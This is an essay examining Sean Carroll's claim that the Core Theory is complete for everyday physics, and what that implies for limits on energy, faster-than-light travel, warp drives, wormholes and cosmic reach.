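The laws of electrons and nuclei determine the best possible superconductor and much else that engineers care about. Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists already have those laws right. He claims that the Core Theory, the Standard Model plus weak gravity, is complete for everything in the everyday-life regime. Physicists will almost certainly discover new particles and forces, but in Carroll's view none of them will affect a bridge, a battery or a brain. If he is right, new physics can't change the limits on any technology that stays in that regime.

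Carroll starts from the claim that nature at low energies behaves like an effective field theory, whatever the deepest laws are. The Core Theory is the effective field theory that fits the evidence. It could fail in the everyday-life regime if the known particles didn't behave as it predicts, or if it left out particles that matter there. Carroll argues that experiments have ruled out both possibilities.

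### Why low-energy physics should be a field theory

Carroll's first step relies on Weinberg's reasoning in *What is Quantum Field Theory, and What Did We Think It Is?* Weinberg thought it very likely that any quantum theory looks like a quantum field theory at low energies, as long as it agrees with relativity there and treats collisions far apart as independent of each other, which is a form of locality. Even if the deepest laws involve strings, or a space made of tiny pieces, physicists would still find fields and particles at low energies. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because nobody has proved it. The arguments for it work only where fields differ slightly from their values in empty space, so they do not cover black holes.

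If Weinberg was right, physicists know roughly where their theory will fail. Newton's law of gravity gave no sign of where it would fail. It fails where gravity is strong, but for all anyone knew in 1800, it might have failed for very weak forces or for objects spinning in a certain direction. The errors of an effective field theory, by contrast, grow with energy, so a theory that works up to 10^11 eV should work at every lower energy, including in machines that nobody has built. This partly answers Cartwright, who would trust the laws of physics only in conditions like those of past experiments.

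Carroll takes 10^11 eV as the highest energy physicists have thoroughly tested. Protons in the Large Hadron Collider collide with over a hundred times as much, but the quarks and gluons inside them share it. He puts the top of the everyday-life regime at 10^9 eV, which leaves a safety factor of 100. These energies are per particle. A speeding bullet has a lot of energy in total, but each of its protons has only about 0.01 eV.

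When physicists derive an effective field theory from a known deeper theory, they can calculate where the effective theory stops working. *Spacetime emergence* (2024) objects that nobody knows the theory beneath the Core Theory, so anyone who speaks of its "low-energy regime" is assuming that the deeper theory is of a suitable kind. This objection is fair, and it means that Carroll's confidence can't be greater than his confidence in Weinberg's conditions. But those conditions have good experimental support of their own, and the Core Theory has passed many tests below 10^11 eV.

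### Could the known particles behave differently?

In most processes, the first correction to the Core Theory is about (E/M)² times the main effect, where E is the energy of the process and M is the energy at which unknown physics sets in. If M is as low as 10^11 eV, the correction is about one part in 10^20 at 10 eV, which is a high energy for chemistry, and about one part in a million for a nuclear reaction at 10^8 eV.

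These estimates assume that the number multiplying each correction is neither huge nor tiny. Physicists have been badly wrong about such numbers before, as with the energy of empty space and supersymmetric particles. But there is another reason to think the corrections to chemistry are small. A correction that changed chemical energies by one part in a million at 10 eV would grow with the square of the energy and be as large as the main effect by 10^4 eV. Physicists would have noticed this, because X-rays ordinarily have that energy.

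A tiny correction to the Core Theory can still matter where the theory predicts that nothing happens. Proton decay would be an example. Searches show that the decay, if it occurs, is extraordinarily slow in ordinary matter, but they do not rule out a way to speed it up.

### Making a new particle out of electrons

The Core Theory could also be missing a particle that matters. Carroll doubts this because of crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory that is easy to see in a drawing.

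In the diagram, time runs from left to right. An electron enters at the lower left and an unknown particle, X, at the upper left. Halfway across, a vertical line joining their paths represents a third particle, Y, which carries the force between them. The electron leaves at the lower right and X at the upper right.

Turning the drawing a quarter turn clockwise puts both ends of the electron's path on the left and both ends of X's path on the right. One end of each path now runs backwards in time, and physicists treat a particle running backwards in time as its antiparticle. The drawing therefore shows an electron and a positron meeting on the left and turning into Y, which turns into X and its antiparticle on the right.

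The same formula gives the probability of both processes, with different values for the energy and angle. So if X can push on electrons strongly enough to matter, colliding electrons and positrons with enough energy will produce it.

CERN's Large Electron-Positron Collider, which ran from 1989 to 2000, made millions of Z bosons, which carry the weak force. Each kind of particle that the Z can decay into shortens its life, and a shorter life spreads out the values that physicists measure for its mass. Physicists express the result as a number of kinds of neutrino, and they got 2.9840 ± 0.0082. Three kinds are known, so this rules out another particle lighter than half the Z's mass, or about 4 × 10^10 eV, that interacts with ordinary matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Even a particle that interacted that strongly would do so far too weakly to matter for technology. Trillions of neutrinos pass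 through each of us every second, and only about one will interact with our atoms in a lifetime.

X might also be too heavy for accelerators to make. If so, it must be rare, because otherwise its gravity would noticeably affect the motions of stars. Carroll calculates that the Solar System can contain at most about three particles of 10^11 eV per litre, compared with more than 10^22 molecules in a litre of air. Heavier particles must be rarer still.

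### How strong could a new force be?

Some particles interact too weakly to detect individually, yet large numbers of them produce a noticeable force. Nobody has detected a single graviton, for example, but the Earth's gravity holds us to the ground. The range of such a force is λ = ħ/mc, where m is the mass of the particle that carries it. A mass of 1 eV gives a range of 0.2 micrometres, and 0.0002 eV gives a millimetre.

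Physicists look for these forces as departures from Newton's law of gravity. They write the energy of two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r as

V = −(Gm₁m₂/r)(1 + αe^(−r/λ))

where α is the strength of the new force relative to gravity. The exponential makes the new force negligible at distances much greater than λ.

The best instrument for testing gravity at short distances is the torsion balance, a weight on a thin wire that twists in response to tiny forces. *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) describes one at the University of Washington. A platinum disc 5.5 centimetres across hangs from a wire 83 centimetres long, and a second disc turns as little as 52 micrometres away, roughly the width of a hair. Both discs have patterns that repeat 18 and 120 times around the circle, so gravity between them twists the hanging disc back and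 forth as the other one turns. An extra force would make the twisting differ from Newton's prediction. A thin metal sheet between the discs blocks electric forces.

Such tests exclude a new force as strong as gravity at ranges above 38.6 micrometres, according to *Scalaron dark matter dynamics* (2025). At much longer ranges, the best limits come from bouncing lasers off the Moon, according to *Dark Matter* (2024).

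| Range of the force | Upper limit on its strength, relative to gravity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 kilometres | 10^-10 | *Dark Matter* |
| A few centimetres | 10^-4 | Murata and colleagues |
| 38.6 micrometres | About 1 | *Scalaron dark matter dynamics* |
| 1 micrometre | 10^9 | Carroll |
| 0.1 nanometres, the size of an atom | 10^30 | Carroll |

The limits weaken at short range because metal shields no longer fit and electric effects overwhelm any other signal. Newer experiments have improved some of these limits. Murata and colleagues report a thousandfold improvement at ranges around 100 nanometres, and experiments that scatter slow neutrons, which have no electric charge, now give the best limits at the size of an atom.

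A new force at the limit of 10^9 times gravity would still be only about 10^-27 of the electric force between two protons. If it had a range of one micrometre, it would pull two gold cubes, each a micrometre wide and with their centres two micrometres apart, together with about 2.5 × 10^-18 newtons. One spare electron on each cube would push them apart more than twenty times as hard. *Magnetic Levitation as a New Probe of Non-Newtonian Gravity* (2025) proposes an experiment that could detect a force of 10^-5 times gravity at two millimetres, a hundred times weaker than present experiments can detect. Discovering such a force would be important for physics, but it would be too weak to be useful in a machine.

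### What Carroll assumes

Carroll assumes quantum mechanics, relativity and locality, and he does not claim to have proved his conclusions. He lists some ways the assumptions might fail. A force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that a brain would produce it but a melon made of the same particles would not. The outcomes of quantum measurements might follow some hidden pattern, or the world might not be entirely physical. He also does not claim that physics is nearly finished, or that the Core Theory helps much with understanding psychology or economics.

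The physicist Don Page takes this kind of possibility more seriously. In *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings* (2020), he says that we have virtually no direct evidence about whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. He is right, since nobody has followed the particles in a living brain closely enough to check. Carroll had answered a similar point in a 2010 blog post, *Seriously, The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Really Are Completely Understood*, writing that a brain's complexity is no evidence that its atoms obey different rules from other atoms. It seems more likely that they obey the same rules, though this is a judgement rather than a test result.

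Quantum computers might be a more practical exception. Their parts have very little energy, so they fall well inside the everyday-life regime. But a large one would need a joint quantum state of many particles, far more complicated than any in which physicists have tested quantum mechanics. If Penrose is right that quantum mechanics must change, it might fail for such states however low the energy is. Unless quantum mechanics is exact, then, we can't rely on energy per particle to judge whether the known laws apply.

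### Which technologies stay inside the regime?

Most existing and proposed technology uses ordinary matter at low energies. *Effective Field Theory for Spontaneously Broken Symmetry* (2024) explains that almost everything we see at large scales results from gravity, or from electromagnetism combined with quantum mechanics. Atomic nuclei matter only through their masses and charges. These laws cover chemistry and molecular machines, which are devices whose working parts are single molecules.

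| Setting | Energy per particle (eV) | Does Carroll's argument cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | A few | Yes |
| Molecular machines | A few or less | Yes |
| Fusion power plants | 10^4 in the fuel, 1.8 × 10^7 from each reaction | Yes |
| Spacecraft at 99% of light speed hitting hydrogen atoms | About 2 × 10^9 | Just above the everyday-life regime, but within the tested range |
| Neutron-star matter | About 10^8 | No, because of its gravity and density |
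| Planck-energy collisions | 1.22 × 10^28 | No |

An object's total energy is a poor guide to whether the known laws apply to it. A one-tonne spacecraft at 99% of light speed has nearly 300 billion times the Planck energy, but that energy is spread among some 6 × 10^29 protons and neutrons that hardly move relative to one another. Only its collisions with gas in space involve unusual energies.

Neutron stars are a borderline case. Accelerators have tested the known laws at the energies of the particles inside them, but the stars' gravity is strong. The quantity GM/rc², which measures the strength of gravity at a distance r from the centre of a mass M, is about 0.2 at a neutron star's surface and 7 × 10^-10 at the Earth's. The known laws probably still hold in neutron stars, since general relativity correctly predicts how pairs of them spiral together. But nobody can reliably calculate how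 such dense matter behaves, so an engineer who wanted to use it would have to rely on experiments.

Carroll also argues from the history of technology. He thinks the last discovery in fundamental physics put to practical use was arguably the pion, in 1947. Later technology, including quantum computers, has used particles and forces that physicists knew by then. The neutrino, first detected in 1956, may be a small exception, because a detector outside a nuclear reactor can monitor the reactor's power by counting neutrinos. But Carroll has good reasons to expect the pattern to continue. The particles that remain to be found either take an enormous accelerator to produce and then decay almost at once, or interact so weakly that nobody could control them.

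Carroll's argument is convincing for the next century or so, but less so for a civilization with millions of years. A particle can be too heavy for our accelerators to make and too rare in nature to matter, yet still be useful to someone who can make it. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, but reactors produce it by the tonne. Many unified theories predict magnetic monopoles, stable particles with a single magnetic pole and a mass of perhaps 10^25 eV. No foreseeable accelerator could make one, but anybody who had one could move it with an ordinary magnet. The argument therefore covers what people can do with the particles they already have, but not everything an advanced civilization might make at high energy and then use at room temperature.

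### Kelvin's limit on the age of the Sun

*Physics of Everday Life* (2019), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, suggests that leading thinkers at many times in history would have made Carroll's claim. The ancient Greeks, or physicists after Newton, probably also believed they understood the physics of everyday life. Michelson's remark about the sixth decimal place fits this pattern, but a better test is a definite limit that physicists calculated from the known laws and that later turned out to be wrong. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated such a limit for the age of the Sun.

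Kragh (2016), in *The Source of Solar Energy, ca. 1840-1910*, describes how it arose. After physicists accepted in the 1840s that energy is conserved, they realized that the Sun must be using something up. Burning was hopelessly inadequate. In 1854 Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that the Sun slowly shrinks and turns gravitational energy into heat. If a mass M gathers from far away into a uniform ball of radius R, it releases

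E = (3/5)GM²/R

For the Sun this is 2.3 × 10^41 joules, enough to keep it shining at its present rate for 19 million years. About half the energy stays inside the Sun as heat, which shortens that time, but the Sun is denser at its centre, which increases the total energy and lengthens it.

In 1862 Kelvin thought it almost certain that the Sun had lit the Earth for less than 500 million years. In an 1887 lecture, reproduced in *Kelvin on the sun*, he said it would be "exceedingly rash" to assume more than 20 million years of past sunlight, or to count on more than five or six million to come. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old and has about five billion years left.

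| Energy source | Joules per kilogram | How long it could power the Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Burning coal | 3 × 10^7 | 5,000 years |
| Gravitational contraction | 1.1 × 10^11 | 19 million years |
| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 6 × 10^14 | 10 billion years, using a tenth of the Sun's mass |

Kelvin calculated correctly but wrongly assumed that physicists knew every important source of energy. Nuclear reactions release roughly ten million times as much energy per atom as chemical ones. Burning coal gives about 4 eV per carbon atom, while fusing hydrogen gives about 7 million eV per atom and splitting uranium about 200 million. The discovery of nuclear energy removed a limit on the age of the Sun and raised the maximum energy anyone could get from a kilogram of fuel, although fusion still releases less than 1% of the energy in the fuel's mass.

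### The clues that Kelvin had

There was evidence against Kelvin's limit all along. Most geologists and evolutionary biologists thought the Earth's history required at least 100 million years. The Sun's predicted shrinkage, about 35 metres a year, was too slow for astronomers to see, so the theory's main checkable result was the Sun's age, which looked too low.

Kelvin himself allowed in 1862 for sources of energy "now unknown to us". In 1878 the geologist James Croll pointed out that physicists' inability to think of another energy source for the Sun did not mean there wasn't one. In 1899 another geologist, Thomas Chamberlin, suggested that atoms might be "the seats of enormous energies" which conditions inside the Sun could release. In 1903 physicists found that a gram of radium gives off about 100 calories an hour, enough to heat a gram of water from freezing to boiling.

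The clues made it much clearer that something was missing than what it was. After 1903 many scientists thought that radium powered the Sun, while Kelvin still insisted in 1906 that gravity was enough. Both explanations were wrong, and Hans Bethe worked out the actual reactions only in 1939.

In another 2010 post, *The Laws Underlying The Physics of Everyday Life Are Completely Understood*, Carroll gave one reason to think the present is different. A hundred years earlier, anyone could have asked a basic question that physics couldn't answer, such as what keeps a table from collapsing. In a follow-up, he added that physicists then couldn't explain why the Sun shines, but that no everyday phenomenon now conflicts with the known laws.

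This difference is real, but it is easier to see in hindsight. Kelvin believed that he could explain sunshine, and most physicists agreed with him. Physicists today are equally sure that the copper superconductors involve nothing beyond electrons and nuclei, though they still dispute the mechanism. They are very probably right, but the absence of an acknowledged failure does not prove it, since Kelvin saw no failure either and was wrong.

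Nuclear reactions involve millions of electronvolts per atom, and no laboratory in 1890 could explore matter at such energies. Physicists have since tested energies about a thousand times higher. Crossing symmetry also gives them a way to search for particles that they haven't thought of. If ordinary matter contained another large and accessible store of energy, involving particles lighter than about 10^11 eV, experiments should have found signs of it.

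### Are dark matter and dark energy similar clues?

Something is probably missing from the known laws. Dark matter is evidence of this, as the age of the Earth once was, and dark energy may be as well. But they look less promising for technology than the energy source that was missing in Kelvin's time, because that source was inside ordinary atoms. Chemists had kept uranium in bottles for a century before anyone noticed its radioactivity.

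Dark matter is thinly spread and hardly interacts with anything. At the density astronomers infer near the Sun, a volume the size of the Earth contains about half a kilogram of it. Dark energy is even more dilute, at about half a joule per cubic kilometre, and nobody knows a way to extract any. Both matter for the fate of galaxies and the universe, but it is hard to see how either could affect a machine on a laboratory bench.

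The Core Theory cannot explain why there is more matter than antimatter. This problem is closer to Kelvin's, because it concerns the protons and neutrons in ordinary things. Unless the universe began with the excess, some process must have created more matter than antimatter, probably at energies far above the everyday-life regime. That process would have changed the number of protons and neutrons minus the number of their antiparticles, and nobody has seen such a change in an experiment.

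## Could undiscovered physics lift the limits on speed and reach?

Nothing we know of can travel faster than light, and the expansion of the universe is carrying most galaxies permanently out of reach. The speed limit comes from relativity, which physicists have tested very precisely. The limit on reach also depends on how dark energy will behave over the next hundred billion years, which nobody knows. Warp drives and wormholes, the best-known ideas for getting around the speed of light, depend on whether enough negative energy can exist.

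### A signal that arrives before it leaves

Pushing an object with mass up to the speed of light, c, would take unlimited energy, but that does not rule out something that moves faster than light from the start. Liberati, Sonego and Visser point out in *Faster-than-c signals, special relativity, and causality* (2001) that relativity only needs a speed that everyone measures to be the same, not a maximum speed. The stronger objection to faster-than-light signals concerns cause and effect.

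Suppose someone on Earth sends a signal at 2c to a receiver two light-years away. By Earth's clocks it takes one year. A ship passes Earth at the moment of sending, heading towards the receiver at v = 0.8c. Relativity gives the time of arrival for the ship's crew as

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

where t is one year and x is two light-years. Then vx/c² is 1.6 years and the square root is 0.6, so t′ is (1 − 1.6)/0.6, or −1 year. For the crew, the signal arrives one year before it leaves. *Superluminal propagation of light in gravitational field and non-causal signals* derives the general rule, that a signal of speed u runs backwards in time for anyone moving in the same direction faster than c²/u. For a signal at 2c, that means anyone faster than half the speed of light.

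Liberati and colleagues argue that this reversal is no more disturbing than jet lag, since everyone can still tell which event was the broadcast and which the reception. The problem arises when somebody replies. According to relativity, the same laws hold for everyone moving at a constant velocity, so if people on Earth can send signals at 2c relative to Earth, a ship's crew can send them at 2c relative to the ship. If a second ship, also travelling at 0.8c, passes the receiver just as the signal arrives, and its crew reply at 2c, the reply reaches Earth just as the original signal leaves. A reply at 3c arrives about 100 days earlier, and it could be an instruction not to send the original.

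Faster-than-light signals could preserve the order of cause and effect if they always travelled at 2c relative to some medium that fills space, as sound travels at a fixed speed relative to air. If the medium is at rest relative to Earth, the reply arrives two years after the original signal left, and all observers agree on that order. *Tachyonic media in analogue models of special relativity* (2023) uses a model based on sound to show how such a medium preserves causality. But the medium would also provide a universal standard of rest, which relativity rules out. Faster-than-light signalling would therefore require giving up either relativity or the ordinary order of cause and effect. Some physicists have suggested that loops in time could exist as long as events on them were consistent, which would also have strange consequences for computing.

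Established physics may already contain a tiny exception to the light-speed limit. Quantum electrodynamics appears to predict that light crossing the gap between two parallel mirrors travels slightly faster than c. By Liberati and colleagues' formula, light between mirrors a micrometre apart gains about two parts in 10^32 in speed, which would save less than 10^-24 seconds over a light-year. The mirrors define a standard of rest, so a single pair can't be used to send messages into the past.

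### How well have physicists tested relativity?

Some theories of quantum gravity predict small violations of relativity that grow with energy. Physicists therefore look for them in very energetic particles from very distant sources.

*KM3NeT Constraint on Lorentz-Violating Superluminal Neutrino Velocity* (Adriani, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) limits how far neutrinos could exceed the speed of light. It uses the most energetic neutrino ever detected, which had about 2.2 × 10^17 eV when it reached a detector in the Mediterranean. A neutrino moving faster than light would quickly lose energy by emitting pairs of electrons and positrons. This one kept its energy over a journey of probably at least three million light-years, so its speed cannot have exceeded that of light by more than about two parts in 10^22. At that limit, it would beat light by about 20 nanoseconds over three million light-years.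 The calculation assumes that electrons do not also travel faster than light, an assumption other experiments have tested. *KM3-230213A* (2026), a review of work on this neutrino, still lists the limit as the strictest for neutrinos.

Similar tests on light have found no sign that its speed changes with energy. Cao, Aharonian and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints on Lorentz Invariance Violation from PeV Gamma Rays of Cygnus X-3*, studied photons of up to 3.7 × 10^15 eV from a double star about 29,000 light-years away. If these photons travelled faster than ordinary light, they would decay or split before reaching Earth, and the source would appear to emit nothing above some energy. The team found no such cutoff. If the excess speed grows with the square of the energy, this limits it to roughly one part in 10^21 for the most energetic photons. *Stringent Tests of Lorentz Invariance Violation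 from LHAASO Observations of GRB 221009A* (2024) used light from the brightest gamma-ray burst on record to look for a speed that changes in direct proportion to energy. The results put the energy scale of any such effect at no less than ten times the Planck energy, although many physicists would have expected the effect to appear at the Planck energy itself.

A violation could also be a preferred direction in space. As the Earth turns and orbits the Sun, a laboratory's orientation and speed change, so the effect would rise and fall with the day and the year. The simplest general framework allows 132 measurable violations for slow-moving electrons, protons and neutrons, and until recently nobody had tested 43 of them. Basson, Biddulph-West and colleagues (2025), in *Complete-Coverage Searches for Lorentz Violation in the Minimal Matter Sector*, set limits on all 43 by reanalysing existing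 experiments, though they considered each violation on its own. *Nonminimal Lorentz Violation in Atomic and Molecular Spectroscopy Experiments* (2026) considers more complicated violations and reports that experiments have constrained only about a quarter of them for electrons, protons and neutrons, and 16% for muons.

All these tests concern known particles. An undiscovered field might have its own standard of rest and carry signals faster than light without having affected any experiment so far. But to send signals through it, a transmitter would have to be made of matter that interacts with the field, and John Collins and colleagues showed in 2004 that quantum effects usually spread violations of relativity from one kind of particle to others. Those effects would have to cancel very precisely for the field to interact with ordinary matter without making it violate relativity too. The speed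 of light is therefore about as secure as any limit in physics.

### Warp drives

General relativity allows a different approach. Nothing can overtake light in its own neighbourhood, but space itself can stretch at any rate. In *The warp drive* (Alcubierre, 1994), the physicist Miguel Alcubierre described a bubble in which space contracts in front of a ship and expands behind it. The geometry is

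ds² = −c²dt² + (dx − v f dt)² + dy² + dz²

where ds² measures the separation between nearby events, v is the bubble's speed, and f falls from 1 at the centre of the bubble to 0 far outside it. Where f is 0, this is ordinary flat space and time. At the centre, the ship moves a distance dx = v dt, so the bracket vanishes and ds² is −c²dt². The ship's clock then keeps pace with clocks on Earth and the crew feel no acceleration, whatever v is. Since nothing in the geometry limits v, it can exceed c.

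The difficulty comes from Einstein's equations, which determine the energy that a given geometry requires. For observers who move with the space around them, the energy density is

−(c²v²/32πG) × (y² + z²)/r² × (df/dr)²

where r is the distance from the bubble's centre. Apart from the minus sign, everything here is positive or zero, so the wall of the bubble always needs negative energy. For a bubble 100 metres in radius with a wall a metre thick, moving at c, the total is equivalent to about half the mass of the Sun.

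Negative energy exists in small amounts. Two uncharged metal plates a micrometre apart attract each other because the space between them has slightly less energy than ordinary empty space, by about 0.0004 joules per cubic metre. But quantum theory limits the amount of negative energy and how long it can last. In 1997 Michael Pfenning and Lawrence Ford applied these limits to Alcubierre's bubble and found that at light speed its wall could be at most about 100 Planck lengths thick. A thinner wall needs more energy, so a 100-metre bubble would need negative energy equivalent to billions of times the mass of all the ordinary matter in the observable universe.

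Several physicists have since looked for warp drives that need only positive energy. Some reported finding faster-than-light ones, but Jessica Santiago, Sebastian Schuster and Matt Visser objected that the energy had been checked for only one set of observers. Energy that is positive for one observer can be negative for another, and a warp drive of the usual kind always needs negative energy for some observer. *A warp drive with predominantly positive invariant energy density* (2025) describes a bubble whose energy is mostly, but not entirely, positive. In 2024 Jared Fuchs and colleagues found a solution with no negative energy for any observer. It is a shell 20 metres in radius with more than twice Jupiter's mass. It moves at no more than a few per cent of the speed of light, and the solution does not include a way to get it moving.

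A faster-than-light warp drive would also raise the problem of replies arriving before the original message was sent. Allen Everett showed in 1996 that two suitable warp bubbles could carry a traveller into the past, and *Warp Drives and Closed Timelike Curves* (2023) treats warp drives mainly as a way to study such violations of causality.

### Wormholes that offer no shortcut

A wormhole, or tunnel through space, would pinch off before anything could get through unless it contained negative energy. Light rays passing through a wormhole converge as they enter and spread out as they leave. The gravity of positive energy only makes light converge, so negative energy is needed to push the rays apart.

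Quantum effects can supply some of the negative energy needed. In 2016 Ping Gao, Daniel Jafferis and Aron Wall studied a wormhole joining two black holes in a simplified universe with a boundary. Linking the two ends from outside sends a pulse of negative energy into the black holes, which briefly opens the wormhole, so something dropped into one black hole can come out of the other. In 2018 Juan Maldacena, Alexey Milekhin and Fedor Popov described a longer-lasting wormhole in ordinary four-dimensional space and time, between two black holes with magnetic charge. Particles circulating through it and back outside supply the negative energy, much as the metal plates do.

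Neither wormhole allows travel faster than light, because the trip through the tunnel takes longer, as measured from outside, than light takes through ordinary space. In a 2020 paper, Maldacena and Milekhin described a wormhole that a person could survive, given some speculative extra physics. A traveller could cross the galaxy in less than a second by their own watch, but friends at home would wait longer than light takes to make the journey.

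These results fit a principle called the averaged null energy condition. Add up the energy that a light ray meets along its whole path, counting pressure in the ray's direction as well as energy density. The condition is that the total cannot be negative:

∫ T_kk dλ ≥ 0

Here T_kk is the energy and pressure that the ray meets, and λ marks the position along it. The ray may pass through negative energy as long as it meets enough positive energy elsewhere. For light moving parallel to the metal plates, for example, pressure exactly cancels the negative energy density. Light moving across the gap meets a negative contribution, but it must also pass through the metal, which has far more positive energy.

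The condition fails for some rays in curved space, including those that go through Maldacena's wormholes. Noah Graham and Ken Olum therefore proposed in 2007 that it holds for every ray that takes the fastest route between any two points on its path. This weaker version allows slow wormholes but forbids shortcuts, because light going through a shortcut would be taking the fastest route. It also forbids most ways of building a time machine.

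Thomas Faulkner and colleagues proved in 2016 that the condition holds for quantum field theories in flat space, and Thomas Hartman and colleagues soon gave another proof from the assumption that no signal travels faster than light. In curved space, physicists have proved Graham and Olum's version only for some simple fields where the curvature is slight. Where space and time themselves have large quantum fluctuations, nobody can be sure of it without a theory of quantum gravity. A shortcut wormhole is therefore less firmly excluded than a faster-than-light particle. But it would allow messages to the past in much the same way, which is a good reason to expect that quantum gravity will forbid it too.

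### How far could anyone go at the speed of light?

Even a civilization that accepts the speed of light as a limit might hope to reach any galaxy eventually. The expansion of the universe prevents this if dark energy is constant. Lengths between distant galaxies will then double about every 12 billion years. On a map that expands with the universe, light sent from Earth will cover only half as much ground in each doubling period as in the one before, so the total distance it can ever cover is finite. Cosmologists call the boundary the cosmic event horizon. Its distance on today's map is

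D = c ∫ dt/a(t)

from now to the end of time, where a is the size of the universe relative to today. According to *On horizons and the cosmic landscape*, a horizon exists exactly when this integral is finite.

In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord works out what this means for a civilization that wants to spread.

| Region around us | Radius in billions of light-years, on today's map |
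|---|---|
| Where we could go and still return | 8.2 |
| Where anything leaving now could go | 16.5 |
| What we can see now | 46.4 |
| What anyone will ever see from here | 62.9 |
| What travellers from here could ever see | 79.4 |

The 16.5-billion-light-year sphere, which Ord calls the affectable universe, contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those in the observable universe. The *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) notes that most of the galaxies in pictures such as the Hubble Deep Field have already crossed the horizon, and we see them only as they were long ago.

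About three galaxies become unreachable every year. Ord notes that this is only one part in five billion of the reachable volume, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the chance of success by even that much. Waiting a million years would lose about 0.02% of the galaxies, and waiting a billion years about 20%. In roughly 150 billion years, even the nearest outside group of galaxies will be unreachable, leaving only the 55 or so galaxies bound to our own.

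At a tenth of the speed of light, a civilization could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling near the speed of light, because volume depends on the cube of distance. The travellers on a fast ship would not have to wait billions of years, however, because time passes more slowly on board. In *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, Heyl (2013) calculated the path of a rocket that accelerates steadily at the strength of Earth's gravity. Its crew could cover 99% of the maximum distance in about a century of their own time. A return trip covering 90% of the maximum for return trips would also take about a century on board, but some 36 billion years would pass on Earth. Relativity allows such a rocket, but nobody knows how to power it or protect it from collisions with gas and dust.

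### If dark energy weakens or strengthens

The horizon depends on general relativity holding over billions of light-years and on dark energy staying constant forever. Observations show only how dark energy has behaved so far. For constant dark energy, the pressure-to-energy ratio w is −1. With the other cosmological values in Ord's paper, the integral for D gives the following distances if w has a different fixed value from now on.

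| w | Farthest point that light leaving now could reach, in billions of light-years |
|---|---|
| −1.1 | 14.3 |
| −1 | 16.5 |
| −0.9 | 19.4 |
| −0.6 | 42 |
| −1/3 or higher | No limit |

If w were −0.9 instead of −1, the sphere we could affect would have about 60% more volume. If w rises above −1/3, or dark energy fades away, the expansion stops accelerating and the horizon disappears. The hints from DESI and supernovae that dark energy is weakening therefore matter for how far we could reach. If we extend the best fit from *Supernovae Unite* into the future, w passes −1/3 when the universe is about 1.9 times its present size. But that formula only summarizes past behaviour, and nobody has a good reason to trust it so far ahead.

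Even if a civilization's reach were unlimited, it would spread slowly. Once matter dominates the expansion of the universe again, the comoving distance light has covered (distance with the expansion factored out) grows as the cube root of time, so going ten times as far takes about a thousand times as long. Ord adds that most matter may have decayed by the time anyone arrived, and that in a large enough universe a civilization would eventually run into others.

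If w stays below −1, dark energy becomes denser as space expands. The expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and distances would become infinite in a finite time, an event called the Big Rip. With w fixed at −1.1, this would happen in about 115 billion years. Heyl shows that a fast rocket would not help its crew escape, because they would reach the end sooner by their own clocks.

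The cosmic event horizon is the limit on speed and reach most likely to change. Dark energy might fade, which could remove the horizon without breaking relativity or requiring negative energy. But no known technology could make dark energy fade.

### Could a civilization make its own universe?

If the rest of this universe is out of reach, a civilization might try to make another one. The idea comes from inflation, the theory that space expanded extremely fast just after the Big Bang. A tiny region with enough energy in its empty space could in principle inflate in the same way. At the energies physicists usually suggest for inflation, the starting material might have a mass of only a few kilograms, but the civilization would have to squeeze it into a region far smaller than a proton.

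In 1987 Edward Farhi and Alan Guth found that, if energy is never negative, general relativity allows such a region to become a universe only if it begins from a singularity, a point of infinite density that nobody knows how to make. In 1990 they and Jemal Guven suggested that a smaller region, made without a singularity, might turn into an inflating one by quantum tunnelling, which lets particles cross barriers they lack the energy to climb. The chance of this is probably tiny, and it can't be calculated reliably without a theory of quantum gravity. In 2006 Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues proposed starting from a magnetic monopole instead, but nobody has found one.

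The new universe would expand into space of its own, without displacing ours. From outside, its makers would see only a microscopic black hole. A ten-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-13 seconds, and the connection would close. To go through, or to get any energy or information back, the makers would have to hold the connection open, which takes negative energy, as it does for a wormhole. Andrei Linde, another founder of inflation theory, suggested that they might be able to leave a message in the new universe's physical constants. Unless the energy conditions fail, they could do no more than that, so they could not use the new universe for resources or refuge.

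## Could undiscovered physics lift the limits on energy and computing?

Unless energy conservation fails, new physics could let a kilogram of fuel release at most about 140 times as much energy as hydrogen fusion does. The possible gain in computing is much larger. The known limits on a computer's speed and memory look fairly secure, but a tiny change to quantum mechanics might make it easy to solve some problems that would otherwise take longer than the age of the universe.

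### How much of a kilogram can become energy?

An object at rest has energy mc², which is 9 × 10^16 joules for one kilogram. Any fuel releases some share of this energy, and what remains weighs less by the same share.

| Process | Share of mass released | Joules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Burning coal (counting the oxygen) | 1 part in 10^10 | 9 × 10^6 |
| Splitting uranium | 0.09% | 8 × 10^13 |
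| Fusing hydrogen into helium | 0.7% | 6 × 10^14 |
| Matter spiralling into a fast-spinning black hole | Up to 42% | 4 × 10^16 |
| Complete conversion | 100% | 9 × 10^16 |

Fusion converts about 0.7% of its fuel's mass to energy, so complete conversion would release about 140 times as much. The step from chemical to nuclear fuel gained a factor of millions, and no later discovery can match that. A civilization with a suitable black hole could already convert 42%, and complete conversion would give it only 2.4 times as much energy.

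A process that released more than 100% of its fuel's mass-energy would have to leave behind something with negative mass. In 1979 Richard Schoen and Shing-Tung Yau proved that general relativity rules this out for any isolated system if its matter has no negative energy. Quantum theory allows a little negative energy, for example between two metal plates, but the plates have far more positive energy.

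### Why doesn't matter turn into energy by itself?

Most of the mass of ordinary matter is in protons and neutrons. Physicists give each of them a baryon number of 1, and each of their antiparticles −1. The total has stayed the same in every process anyone has observed. The proton is the lightest particle with a baryon number, so it can't decay into lighter particles without changing the total. Fission and fusion only regroup protons and neutrons, releasing energy from small differences in how tightly nuclei bind them. Even turning hydrogen into iron, which has some of the most tightly bound nuclei, would release only 0.9% of the mass as energy.

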